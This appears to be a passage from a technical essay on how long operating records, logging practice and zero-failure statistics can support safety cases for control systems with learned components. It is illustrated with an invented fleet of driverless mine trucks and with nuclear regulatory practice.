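# Using long operating records as evidence in safety cases for AI-assisted control systems

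## Safety cases, operating records and the example used here

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of UK nuclear plants write safety cases for their regulator, and developers of driverless vehicles have taken up the practice. The evidence can include an operating record, which is the logged history of a system in real use. It covers how much the system operated, in which version and under which conditions, and what went wrong.

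The value of four accident-free years as evidence of safety depends on which system was running during those years, where it ran, and whether the same system will stay in use. These questions are harder to answer when the controller contains a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Nobody can tell from the code what such a part will do, or what a new round of training has changed.

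### Claims, arguments and evidence

Nuclear regulators have agreed on definitions for the parts of a safety case. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of eleven bodies from nine countries, defines a claim as a statement that people can show and agree to be true or false, evidence as the facts or data that support a claim, and an argument as the reasoning that connects the two. For example, the claim might be that a driverless truck stops for people in its path, and the evidence might be a thousand test runs with dummies. The argument has to include reasons to believe that those runs represent the people the truck will actually meet, including someone crouching behind a tyre.

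The argument is the part of a safety case most easily left out, but without it, a claim and a folder of test reports are not yet a safety case. The Task Force wants every item of evidence tied logically to a specific claim. "The system is safe" is too vague to test, so engineers break it into sub-claims until they reach statements that evidence can directly support or refute.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems for the UK's defence laboratory, also ask engineers to write down defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a logged collision. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is false. For example, the whole log may come from the dry season, while the trucks will now work through the rains. Long operating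 records are especially open to undercutting defeaters, because people can agree on the number of hours and still disagree about whether those hours are evidence about the present system.

### Acting on demand and controlling continuously

Some safety systems act only occasionally. A reactor protection system may do nothing visible for months, until a temperature crosses a limit and it has to shut the reactor down. Each occasion on which a system must act correctly is called a demand, and the natural measure for such a system is its probability of failure per demand, the chance that it fails dangerously on a randomly chosen demand. Other systems, such as flight-control software, operate continuously, and engineers state their failure rate per hour. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives an example of each. The software-based protection system of the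 Sizewell B reactor in England had a requirement of one failure per thousand demands (10⁻³), whereas a requirement for aircraft flight control might be a failure probability of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how often demands occur.

This distinction affects how much evidence an operating record provides. A protection system can be energised for ten years and meet only a handful of demands, in which case its record provides very little evidence. A continuous controller gains experience every hour, but its record is harder to analyse statistically because what it does now depends on what it did a moment ago. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, restricts statistical testing to demand-based systems and expects every test to start with the system in an identical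 state.

Driving is continuous but divides naturally into units. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, treat it as a series of demands, each of which can be a trip, a mile or a kilometre. They acknowledge that successive demands are not truly independent, but consider independence a tolerable approximation as long as mishaps are rare.

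### Where AI enters a control system

A learned component can sit in several places in a control system, and its place determines what the operating record is a record of.

The AI component may be used only for perception. For example, a neural network turns camera images into a list of obstacles, and conventional code decides how to respond to them. The main failure to consider is then a missed obstacle, which is dangerous only if no later part of the system compensates for it.

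An AI model may advise a control-room operator, for example to start a second pump, and the operator then decides whether to do it. The operating record reflects the performance of the model and the operator together, and it may be clean in large part because operators ignored bad advice. Reviewers can check this only if the log includes the model's advice as well as the operator's actions.

A third possibility is that the model adjusts set points. A conventional control loop holds a furnace at a target temperature, and the model picks the target within limits that engineers fixed beforehand. These limits restrict the harm a bad choice can do. But the model's choices also determine how much of the permitted range the plant uses, so a new model can run old equipment in conditions that the record barely covers.

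Finally, the learned part may steer or brake a machine directly, under a safety monitor. The monitor is a separate and usually simpler part that checks the controller and can force a safe state. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues build such a monitor from guards on the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. Bishop and colleagues argue that the opacity of the learned part still matters even with a good monitor, at least for cars on public roads. Hazardous situations can be subtle to detect and hard to resolve, and nobody can estimate how effective a monitor is without reference to the particular vehicle it monitors. A monitor that catches nearly all the mistakes of one controller may do badly with another that makes different kinds of mistakes.

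Regulators have yet to settle much of what they will ask for in each of these arrangements. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators consider both the consequences of an AI failure and the AI's level of autonomy, according to NEI Magazine's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*. Their joint paper, CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for developing artificial intelligence systems in nuclear applications* (2024), commits them to little, since according to its disclaimer it represents neither requirements nor guidance.

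### Why operating evidence matters more for a learned component

With conventional software, engineers can check the code line by line against a specification. They also use static analysis, which examines source code without running it to find inconsistencies and undesirable constructs. For the most critical systems, ONR expects this analysis to be rigorous, with formal inspections and checks on how the code behaves at the boundaries of its input ranges. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software explains that regulators care so much about the code because it is the most accurate description available of what the software does in the system.

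That is no longer true in any useful sense for a learned obstacle detector. The code that runs the network may be short and correct, but the network's response to a person depends on a very large set of numerical weights that no engineer wrote and that correspond to no line of a specification. Often there is no adequate specification, because nobody knows how to write down which arrangements of pixels show a human being. Bishop and colleagues conclude that machine learning undermines the mature verification methods, and that safety arguments for driverless vehicles must therefore rest on empirical evidence, first from simulation and then from the road.

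Losing one kind of support makes a safety case rely more on the empirical evidence without making that evidence any stronger, and it may not be sufficient. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software holds that its positions still apply to machine learning. One of them is that operating experience alone does not give enough evidence to justify a safety system, or even a system of lesser safety importance. Regulators therefore still want evidence about the learned controller itself, which the technology makes scarce, and they will not accept a long operating record in its place.

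### The UK's two-part demand

Industries differ in how they handle software whose reliability is hard to demonstrate. Western civil aviation regulators ask developers to show that they followed high-quality practices, rather than to demonstrate statistically that design faults are rare enough. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for two things, which it calls the legs of the case, and its approach is a good model for using operating evidence alongside other evidence.

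The first leg is production excellence. The plant's operator has to show that the supplier worked to current standards from the first specification to the commissioned system, under a proper quality management system, and tested every function. The second leg is independent confidence-building. A team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished product, preferably with different methods from the supplier's own, and assesses the whole test programme. Statistical testing is usually part of this second leg. Engineers draw test demands at random, in proportion to how often each kind would occur in operation, and count the failures. To show at 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than one demand in ten thousand, ONR expects about 46,000 tests without a failure. It also regards one in ten thousand as the best figure that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety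 system.

Extra strength in one leg can reduce what the regulator requires of the other, but both have to be sound. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the operator has to fix them, re-examine the production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks. This seems right, because the faults the team found are also evidence about faults it missed.

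Sizewell B shows how the legs worked out in practice. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts how its protection software was assessed. The software originally had to meet a target of one failure in ten thousand demands, but in the licensing discussions of the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one in a thousand would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the revised figure on qualitative evidence, mainly the quality of production and extensive static analysis. The software went through large-scale statistical testing only after they had licensed the reactor, and the tests supported the weaker,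 one-in-a-thousand claim at high confidence. The discussions did not make clear how confident the assessors had been in either figure.

In this scheme, an operating record is evidence similar to statistical testing. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software allows earlier operation the same kind of credit as factory or site tests, but not as evidence that the design is good. Several safety standards grant comparable credit, on their own conditions, under the name "proven in use". In a test campaign, engineers choose the mix of demands and have some means of judging whether each result was correct, whereas in service the mix depends on the site and a failure is logged only if someone or something notices it. The advantage of service records is that the demands are real rather than simulated.

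### What has to stay fixed for a record to count

A configuration is the exact set of hardware, software, model weights, settings and procedures in operation at a given time. A retrained network is a new configuration even if no code has changed. According to World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*, the Canadian, UK and US regulators see a possible benefit in AI that could be retrained to learn from new experience. But retraining also makes it harder to keep an operating record. For safety-critical programs, Littlewood recommends the conservative rule of treating a program as new after any fix and counting only the failure-free operation since then.

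The operating profile is how often each kind of condition or demand occurs in use. Writing about ordinary software in 2000, Littlewood pointed out that a program's reliability is specific to a particular environment, and that no technique then available could use test results from one environment to predict reliability in another. There is no reason to think this problem is smaller for a learned detector trained mostly on images from clear days.

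Exposure is the amount of operation over which failures are counted, in hours, kilometres or demands. A dangerous failure is one that caused, or could cause, the harm that the safety case is about. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini note that safety engineers would normally want to count potential accidents, but may have to count only serious actual ones because those are what people report. A claim that some class of event happens less than once in so many hours also depends on somebody having identified the class completely, which no amount of operation can prove.

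### An invented fleet of mine trucks

The worked numbers from here on come from an invented example. No real mine or manufacturer stands behind it.

A mine runs fifty driverless haul trucks. On each truck, a learned obstacle detector looks for people, vehicles and rocks, and the driving software slows or stops the truck when the detector reports something. An independent stopping system acts as a safety monitor and can brake the truck on its own. Each truck ran 6,000 hours a year for four years. It loads, hauls, tips and returns in half-hour cycles, and each cycle counts as one demand, so exposure can be stated in hours or cycles. A dangerous failure means that the truck as a whole, detector and stopping system together, fails to slow or stop when that failure could injure someone, whether or not anyone is hurt. If the detector misses a rock but the stopping system brakes in time, the truck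 has not failed dangerously, though the miss is still worth logging.

After the four years the mine retrained the detector on new data, and the fleet has been running with the new version since.

| Detector in use | Hours | Half-hour cycles | Dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,200,000 | 2,400,000 | 0 |
| Retrained | 75,000 | 150,000 | 0 |

The safety case has to show, with 95% confidence, that the fleet as it now runs has at most one dangerous failure per million hours. This target is modest compared with one per billion hours for aircraft. A mine is also about as favourable a setting as a driverless vehicle can have. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini describe a range of vehicles, with heavy trucks in open mines at the easy end and cars sold by the million for use on any public road at the hard end. Vehicles at the easy end operate in small numbers on well-understood tasks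 in protected surroundings, with less pressure to evolve quickly.

The mine's case is still not straightforward, because the original detector accounts for sixteen times as many hours as the retrained one and is no longer on any of the trucks.

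## Assembling an operating record that can bear statistics

The mine's table shows no dangerous failures in 1,275,000 hours, and the rest of its safety case depends on that count. The trucks' computers log speeds, detections and brake commands, but people decide which events were dangerous failures, and an event can count as one even if it caused no harm. If an engineer reclassifies a single near miss as a dangerous failure, the mine no longer has a failure-free record.

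### Rules to settle before looking at the data

The engineers should first write down what they will count. The mine's definition of a dangerous failure is too vague, because people will disagree about which failures "could injure someone". If a truck stops six metres from a surveyor, one engineer may call it a normal stop and another a lucky escape. A more usable definition might be any event in which the truck, without human intervention, would have come within two metres of a person on foot or an occupied vehicle while moving faster than walking pace. Other thresholds might work as well, but the engineers have to choose them before they see the events, because afterwards they could pick the ones that keep the count at zero. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, likewise want the rule for deciding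 whether a safety monitor should have stepped in to be fixed beforehand. They add that the rule must not use the monitor's own score, since the check would then be circular.

The mine also has to choose a unit of exposure. Hours suit its target, which is a rate per hour, but a truck queuing at a shovel accumulates hours at almost no risk, so the mine has to decide at the start whether queuing counts. Counting half-hour cycles can overstate how often the detector was tested. If only one cycle in a thousand brings a person into a truck's path, the original detector had to find a person about 2,400 times in its 2.4 million cycles, and the retrained detector about 150 times in its 150,000. The mine should log these encounters too, using location tags on the workers, because a count made by the detector would leave out anyone it missed.

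Adding up hours across fifty trucks also hides how long each one ran without a break. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives no confidence that it will run for two hours. One of their example programs has a counter that wraps round to zero after 65,535, so it works correctly 65,535 times and then fails. Another mishandles 29 February. Someone who started it on 1 March 2016 would have seen 35,040 hours without a fault, then a failure the next day. If the mine restarts every truck at the end of a shift, its 1.2 million hours include no evidence about a second day of continuous running, and nobody will notice this unless the log includes the restarts.

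Every entry also needs the configuration that was running and the conditions at the time. Daniels and Tudor set conditions for using statistics on software reliability that are similar to those in Ladkin (2013), *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*: hours from the same software version, the same mix of inputs as in the intended use, and reliable detection of failures. They agree on this even though Daniels and Tudor distrust most such statistics and criticise a paper that Ladkin wrote with Littlewood defending them. Engineers who pool the records of two versions at the time cannot separate them later, so it is better to keep them apart and merge them afterwards if needed. Nodine and colleagues logged detailed data on a large scale in a US field trial of connected cars, cited by Salako and Muhammad. They recorded vehicle data ten times a second with synchronised video, and analysts later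 added the weather, lighting and road layout.

Some events will remain doubtful, perhaps because dust covered a camera. The mine could have two engineers independently judge each one, without knowing which detector was running, and count any event they cannot settle as a dangerous failure.

The rules also have to cover events outside the permitted conditions, such as when a truck keeps hauling after fog has cut visibility below the limit. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, would leave accidents in such conditions out of the count because the safety claim does not extend to them. This is logical, but if the truck was supposed to recognise the fog and park, carrying on was itself a failure, and the mine should count it.

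### Finding failures that nobody reported

Ladkin uses an invented case to show how a clean log can mislead. A supplier's temperature sensor has run for half a million hours in a hundred installations without a dangerous failure. The supplier then fits new peripheral chips and sells the sensor to a plant where extreme heat is routine. Extreme heat led to a shutdown and a restart in the old plants, but in the new one it makes the chips repeatedly send four error signals at once. On the third such burst, the error log's memory overflows and the software stops. The sensor now fails dangerously about once every two weeks. Ladkin asks whether a failed logger correctly logs its own failure, a fair question for any fleet whose failure count comes from the machines' own logs.

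The mine can guard against this by having each truck send a regular signal to a computer elsewhere. It then excludes hours with a gap in the signal from the exposure until someone establishes what happened, but still counts any failure found in the gap. Staff should compare the log with records that other people keep for other reasons, such as repair orders, the first-aid book and radio calls. They can also put a dummy on the haul road and check that the encounter appears in the log.

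Comparing two independent sources gives a rough estimate of how many near misses both missed. Suppose the trucks logged 40 near misses in a year, workers reported 30, and 24 appear in both lists. The trucks caught 24 of the workers' 30, or 80 per cent. If they caught the same share of all near misses, there were about 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing from both. The true number will be higher if the same conditions cause both sources to miss events. Dust, for example, might hide the worker from the cameras and the truck from the worker.

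### Errors without consequences

Even a complete list of dangerous failures can understate how often the learned component makes mistakes. A control-room worker may see on video that a truck has not slowed for a grader and stop it by radio. The stopping system may brake after the detector misses a rock. Or the detector may fail for two seconds on an empty road, where there was nothing to detect.

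Under the mine's definition, the radio stop may hide a dangerous failure, because the worker is not part of the truck. The missed rock is not counted, but it still matters because the mine may later replace the detector and keep the stopping system. The two-second lapse is the hardest to find because nothing braked and nobody noticed. Engineers can look for such lapses by running a slower, more accurate network over stored images and comparing its output with the detector's.

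An error of this kind becomes dangerous when it coincides with a hazard. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a model that combines road hazards with imperfect perception and imperfect safety monitors to calculate the likelihood of a fatal accident. If the mine moves a footpath to run beside the haul road, accidents can become more likely even though the detector errs as often as before, and operators who log only accidents would have no warning.

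### Replaying what would have happened

If no person or system intervened, later data show whether the truck should have stopped. After an intervention, the later data may not be enough to tell, because a safe outcome after braking does not prove that the braking was necessary. Engineers have to use the data from before the intervention to simulate what the rest of the system would have done without it.

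Suppose the stopping system brakes for a person 32 metres ahead while the truck is travelling at 10 metres per second. In the replay, the engineers assume that the detector would have reported the person one second later, so the truck covers 10 metres before the driving software brakes. At a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs another 10²/(2 × 2.5) = 20 metres and stops two metres short of the person, so on this calculation it did not need the stopping system. But if the road was wet and the deceleration was only 2 metres per second squared, the truck would need 25 metres to brake and would hit the person at about 12 kilometres an hour. The one-second delay is also uncertain, because the cameras did not record what they would have seen if the truck had kept going without braking.

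The person might also have jumped aside. Salako and Muhammad describe how Schwall and colleagues used Waymo's public-road data to model the paths the cars would have followed and how other road users would have responded. Terrosi and colleagues worked in simulation, so they could record a controller's runs and replay them with the safety monitor enabled. Salako and Muhammad warn that such results depend on the model and may not be definitive. The mine should therefore choose its simulator and braking assumptions when it writes the counting rules, and replay each event over the plausible range of values. If the answer changes within that range, the rule for doubtful cases applies.

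### Why takeover counts are a poor substitute

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the rate at which people take over from a self-driving car is not a safety indicator. Testing rules at the time required developers to report takeovers. Counting them is less laborious than replaying each one, and they are far more frequent than serious accidents, so a trend shows up quickly. But people also take over when there is no danger, because they do not trust the car in unfamiliar traffic or because the ride is uncomfortable. They also fail to take over in real danger that neither they nor the car has recognised, and if luck prevents an accident, nothing goes into the log.

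These errors would matter less if they stayed constant, but people supervise differently as the machine improves. If the mine's radio stops fall from forty a month to ten after retraining, it could mean that the detector improved, or that the control-room staff came to trust the trucks and watched the screens less closely. Once managers use the number of stops as a safety target, staff also have a reason not to press the button.

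Extrapolating the trend is also a problem, because a safety case needs a prediction about the latest update, and a downward trend over many updates does not mean that every update was an improvement. A bad update could raise the failure rate sharply, and the forecast would not change until the next failures occurred. Zhao and colleagues, who earlier fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's takeover data, still consider such forecasts useful for planning tests. The individual takeovers also remain worth studying as near misses, provided that someone works out what each one was.

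### What a log loses without failure types

The types of failure matter as well as their number. Salako and Muhammad consider a car's safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow the controller's plan or to intervene. An unnecessary intervention is a false positive, and a missed one is a false negative. Four entries from their invented log show how they label each decision:

| Entry | Speed (m/s) | Distance to object (m) | Monitor's decision | Correct decision | How they know | Result |
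|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | 14.9 | 23.1 | Intervene | Intervene | Replay | Correct |
| 420 | 14.8 | 22.4 | Intervene | Allow | Replay | False positive |
| 421 | 14.6 | 21.6 | Allow | Allow | Observation | Correct |
| 422 | 14.5 | 20.9 | Allow | Intervene | Observation | False negative |

All four belong to one slice of operation, with a single software version, dry daytime city driving and speeds of 10 to 15 metres per second. Entry 418, at 15.1 metres per second, falls outside it. In the example, the slice contains 50,000 decisions, of which 49,996 are correct, two are false positives and two are false negatives. A less detailed log might record only "four failures", without separating the two kinds of error.

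Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference to examine the effect of this loss of detail. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities with the data. An assessor can rarely defend such a complete set of beliefs. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the lowest confidence that any set of initial probabilities consistent with those beliefs would give.

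Their assessor is 90 per cent sure beforehand that the monitor meets its target of at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per decision, and wants 95 per cent confidence in some looser bound. The assessor also accepts that no monitor is perfect, and so sets a floor below which the failure probability cannot lie. This floor can apply to both types of failure combined or to each type separately. With two kinds of floor and two kinds of log, there are four cases and a theorem for each. When the bound is no stricter than the target, the lowest confidence has the same form in all four:

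confidence = aG / (aG + (1 − a)B)

Here a is the prior confidence of 0.9. G is the lowest probability of the observed log under any monitor that meets the target, and B is the highest probability of the same log under any monitor that violates the bound.

If the log contains no failures, the four theorems give identical results. The probability of a clean log depends only on the combined failure probability, so a log without failure types has lost nothing. After a single failure the results diverge. Suppose the monitor has made about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, enough for 95 per cent confidence in a certain bound, and then fails once. The assessor asks how many more correct decisions would restore that confidence:

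| Theorem | Log gives failure types? | Floor applies to | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Both types combined | About 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | No | Each type | About 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | Yes | Both types combined | No number is enough |
| 4 | Yes | Each type | About 10¹³ |

Theorem 3 gives this result because a floor on the combined probability still allows a monitor that meets its target and whose rare failures are all misses, never false alarms. Such a monitor could not have raised the false alarm that was observed, so G is zero and so is the confidence, however long the monitor then runs without failing. In Theorem 4, each type of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. A false alarm from a good monitor is then very unlikely but still possible, and enough further operation can outweigh it.

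An assessor with the cruder log would therefore expect to need only about a thousandth of the evidence that Theorem 4 requires to recover from the failure, while believing that the calculation was conservative. Salako and Muhammad call such conclusions dangerously optimistic. The size of the gap depends heavily on the floors, and few engineers would hold the belief behind Theorem 3, that a good monitor might never raise a false alarm. But ruling it out takes evidence about each type of failure, which requires logs that distinguish them. If the types can no longer be recovered, the assessor can repeat the calculation for every possible split and keep the lowest result. For example, two failures could be two false positives, two false negatives or one of each.

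These calculations use invented data and illustrative targets that do not translate into accident rates for a whole vehicle. They assume correct labels, leave out near misses and differences in severity, and apply only between significant updates. Most also treat successive decisions as independent. The mine's own log has no dangerous failures, so recording failure types would not change its calculation today. Failure types will matter after the first failure, but it may be too late to start recording them then.

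### What a log loses without operating conditions

Popov compares two ways of analysing the same driving. A black-box model uses only the total miles and accidents. His white-box model counts these separately for each operating condition, such as motorway or heavy rain, and also estimates how often each condition occurs. In his contrived example, five cars drive 100 miles each through five conditions without an accident. The table gives the confidence that the accident probability per mile is no higher than a stated limit.

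| Method | At most 0.002 per mile | At most 0.003 per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 500 miles | 41% | 82% |
| Black box, complete prior beliefs | 56% | 91% |
| Black box, conservative Bayesian inference | 54% | 93% |
| White box | 36% | 76% |

With the white-box model, 500 miles without an accident reduce confidence. The most dangerous condition started with an expected rate of 6.6 accidents per thousand miles and an expected 10 per cent share of the driving. The clean record lowers the expected rate to 4.7, but 127 of the 500 miles were driven in that condition, so its estimated share rises to about 23 per cent. Averaged over all five conditions, Popov's figures imply a rise from about 2.3 accidents per thousand miles to 2.5. With the original shares, the average would have fallen to about 2.0, so the loss of confidence comes entirely from the mix of conditions in which the cars drove.

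That is bad news only if the 500 miles represent future use. If a test manager sent the cars to difficult roads on purpose, their mileage is little evidence of where customers will drive, and Popov's update of the shares would be a mistake. The mine could instead take the future mix from its haul plan, but it would still need its record broken down by condition. Popov (2026) adds in his keynote, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, that a fleet's average mix of conditions may not apply to a particular vehicle, such as a truck that always works the night shift.

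Popov concludes that conservative Bayesian inference does not guarantee conservative answers. Salako and Muhammad reply that the guarantee holds only for the evidence and statistical model the assessor supplies, and that the method would have been conservative if it had included the operating conditions. This seems right, but it does not answer Popov's other complaint, that the method is too sensitive to accidents. With two accidents in the 500 miles, its confidence in the 0.002 limit falls to about 0.003 per cent, against 34 per cent for the white-box model. Popov acknowledges a weakness in his own model, which assumes that experience in one condition provides no evidence about the accident rate in another, although the same fault could cause accidents in both.

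### The log the mine should keep

The mine needs the following entries for each truck, all on a common clock:

| Entry | What to record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Start and end of each cycle, time spent moving and queuing, every restart | To count hours and cycles consistently and find the longest continuous run |
| Configuration | Versions of the detector's weights, driving software and stopping system, plus settings, cameras and operating procedures | To keep hours from different configurations apart |
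| Conditions | Light, dust, rain, road surface, gradient, route and traffic, whenever they change | To compare past use with planned use |
| Encounters | Each time a person or occupied vehicle comes within stopping distance, from location tags | To count real demands without relying on the detector |
| Decisions | Detector reports and stopping-system outputs, with speed and distance | To find errors that had no consequences |
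| Interventions | Who or what stopped the truck, when, and the stated reason | To select events for replay |
| Failure type | Missed hazard, late response or needless stop, and whether the detector or the whole truck failed | To keep the calculation conservative after a failure |
| Judgement | Both reviewers' decisions, the rule they applied, and the simulator version and range of assumptions for any replay | To let an outsider repeat the decision |
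| Gaps | Every interruption in the truck's regular signal, and what staff found | To remove unobserved hours from the exposure |

Storing all the camera data from fifty trucks may be impractical. The mine could keep the full data from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after each intervention, encounter or reported near miss. It could also keep the full data from one cycle in every 200, picked at random before the cycle begins. The fleet completes 600,000 cycles a year, so reviewers would have about 3,000 to check for errors that nobody noticed.

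## Calculating what a record without accidents supports

The mine's log for the original detector shows no dangerous failures in 1.2 million hours, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. A fleet averaging one dangerous failure every two million hours would have a better than even chance of producing the same log. The engineers can calculate how high the true rate could be before a log with no dangerous failures would be surprising.

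### From zero failures to a bound

Assume for now that the trucks fail dangerously at a constant rate of r per hour, and that what happens in one hour has no influence on the next. The chance of a clean hour is then 1 − r. The chance of T clean hours in a row is (1 − r)^T, which is almost exactly e^(−rT) when r is small. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the bound at 95% confidence:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3.0 and r ≈ 3.0/T

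For the trucks, the upper bound is 3.0 divided by 1.2 million hours, or 2.5 dangerous failures per million hours, which is two and a half times the target. Supporting the target would take 3.0 million hours without a dangerous failure. The fleet runs 300,000 hours a year, so the original detector would have needed ten years, but the mine replaced it after four. The retrained detector's 75,000 hours support a much weaker bound of 40 per million hours.

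At 99% confidence, the 3.0 becomes ln 100, or about 4.6. This explains ONR's figure of about 46,000 failure-free tests for one failure in ten thousand demands. For one failure in a thousand, Bishop and colleagues give 4,602 failure-free demands.

Counting cycles instead of hours gives the same bound. The record has 2.4 million clean cycles, which gives a bound of 1.25 failures per million cycles, or 2.5 per million hours at two cycles an hour. For the original detector's roughly 2,400 encounters with people, the bound is one dangerous failure in 800 encounters. A manager who finds 1.2 million hours reassuring may find this bound less so, although the evidence is the same.

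In this calculation, "95% confidence" means that if the accident rate were 2.5 per million hours or higher, the chance of a log this long containing no accidents would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 2.5 per million hours.

A fleet can also meet the claimed rate and still be likely to fail this test. If its true rate is one failure per million hours, it has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3.0 million hours without one. To have a 90 per cent chance, it needs a true rate of about one per 28 million hours. Anyone who plans to demonstrate a rate this way therefore needs a system with a far lower true rate than the one they intend to claim, to have a good chance of succeeding.

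### One or two failures

Once there are failures in the log, the engineers ask how likely it would be to see so few. If the expected number of failures is m = rT, the chance of none is e^(−m), the chance of at most one is e^(−m)(1 + m), and the chance of at most two is e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2). These chances fall to 5 per cent when m is about 3.0, 4.7 and 6.3. For the original detector's 1.2 million hours, that gives:

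| Dangerous failures | 95% bound, per million hours | Confidence in the target | Hours needed for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 70% | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.0 | 34% | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 5.2 | 12% | 6.3 million |

One failure halves the confidence and adds nearly six years of operation to the demonstration.

The last column is only valid if the mine chooses the number of allowed failures in advance. Suppose it plans for 3.0 million hours without a failure, has one, and then extends the run to 4.7 million. A fleet that only just misses the target would have two chances to pass. It has a 5 per cent chance of passing with no failures in the first 3.0 million hours, and a 2.6 per cent chance of passing with one failure in those hours and none in the extension. The total risk of accepting it is therefore 7.6 per cent, rather than the 5 per cent that each calculation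 gives on its own.

The table also assumes that the mine leaves the trucks unchanged after a failure, which is very unlikely. Littlewood's conservative rule counts only the operation since the last fix, so a fix would reset the exposure to zero.

### Failure rates too low to test

An operating record can only just demonstrate the mine's target. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, the same formula requires 3.0 billion failure-free hours. A thousand aircraft that each fly about 3,300 hours a year would need about 900 years to log that many.

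In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend the requirement of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They object, however, that nobody can show that software meets the requirement.

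They make the point with Bayesian statistics. Take an observer who considers every failure rate equally likely beforehand and then sees t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that this observer should give to another t clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the future period t equals the failure-free period already observed, t₀, the chance of getting through it without failure is one half. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program is as likely as not to fail within the next 1,000, and even odds of surviving a billion hours require a billion failure-free hours first. An observer with favourable prior beliefs can do better, but nearly all of the support for the conclusion then has to come from those beliefs. In one example, someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after a thousand-hour test must already believe in roughly a million failure-free hours before the test begins.

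Showing that a system is highly reliable still takes long testing when engineers fix the faults they find. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a command and control system whose engineers repaired it after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testers tend to find the frequent faults early, and the rare ones that remain take ever longer to appear. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution. Any repair can also introduce a new fault, with no limit on how serious it might be.

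Other kinds of evidence are weaker than they look. Suppose a company's development method has produced n successful systems and no failures. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92 per cent, and this assumes that the new system resembles the old ones and that someone verified the ten successes. Mathematical proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate.

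Engineers also can't simply multiply the failure rates of two separate systems, because the same conditions can make both fail. Thick dust, for example, makes a person hard to find for both a detector and a stopping system. If each misses one person in a thousand, both will miss the same person more often than the one in a million encounters that multiplication gives. To measure how much more often, engineers would have to wait for joint failures, which brings back the original problem of too little data. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion about life-critical software in 1993 and also rejected the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

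Some software-based products are very reliable. Telephone switches in the US reportedly kept to three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But their owners learned this afterwards, from the operating statistics of a great many copies. The 1993 argument still holds because it depends on the amount of evidence available, not on a particular statistical technique. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surroundings so that the software does not need to be so reliable, for example by adding a simple, separate safety mechanism. The mine has done this with its stopping system, but its target applies to the whole truck and so still includes any failures that the software and the stopping system share.

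### The mileage for road vehicles

Cars need less evidence than airliners, but they still need hundreds of millions of miles. The best-known calculation comes from Kalra and Paddock's 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. In 2013, human drivers in the US had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company needs 275 million miles without a fatality, which is ln 20 divided by the human rate. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) reproduce this calculation in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* to compare it with their own method.

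Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes even more driving, about 5 billion miles by RAND's estimate for a rate 20 per cent lower. Zhao and colleagues point out that cars with exactly that rate would have about 43 fatal events over that distance.

### Adding what the engineers knew beforehand

Unlike the formula 3.0/T, conservative Bayesian inference takes into account what the engineers knew about the trucks before the first shift. Suppose the mine's engineers were 80 per cent sure beforehand that the trucks have at most one dangerous failure per ten million hours, a tenth of the target rate, but were not willing to say anything else about the rate.

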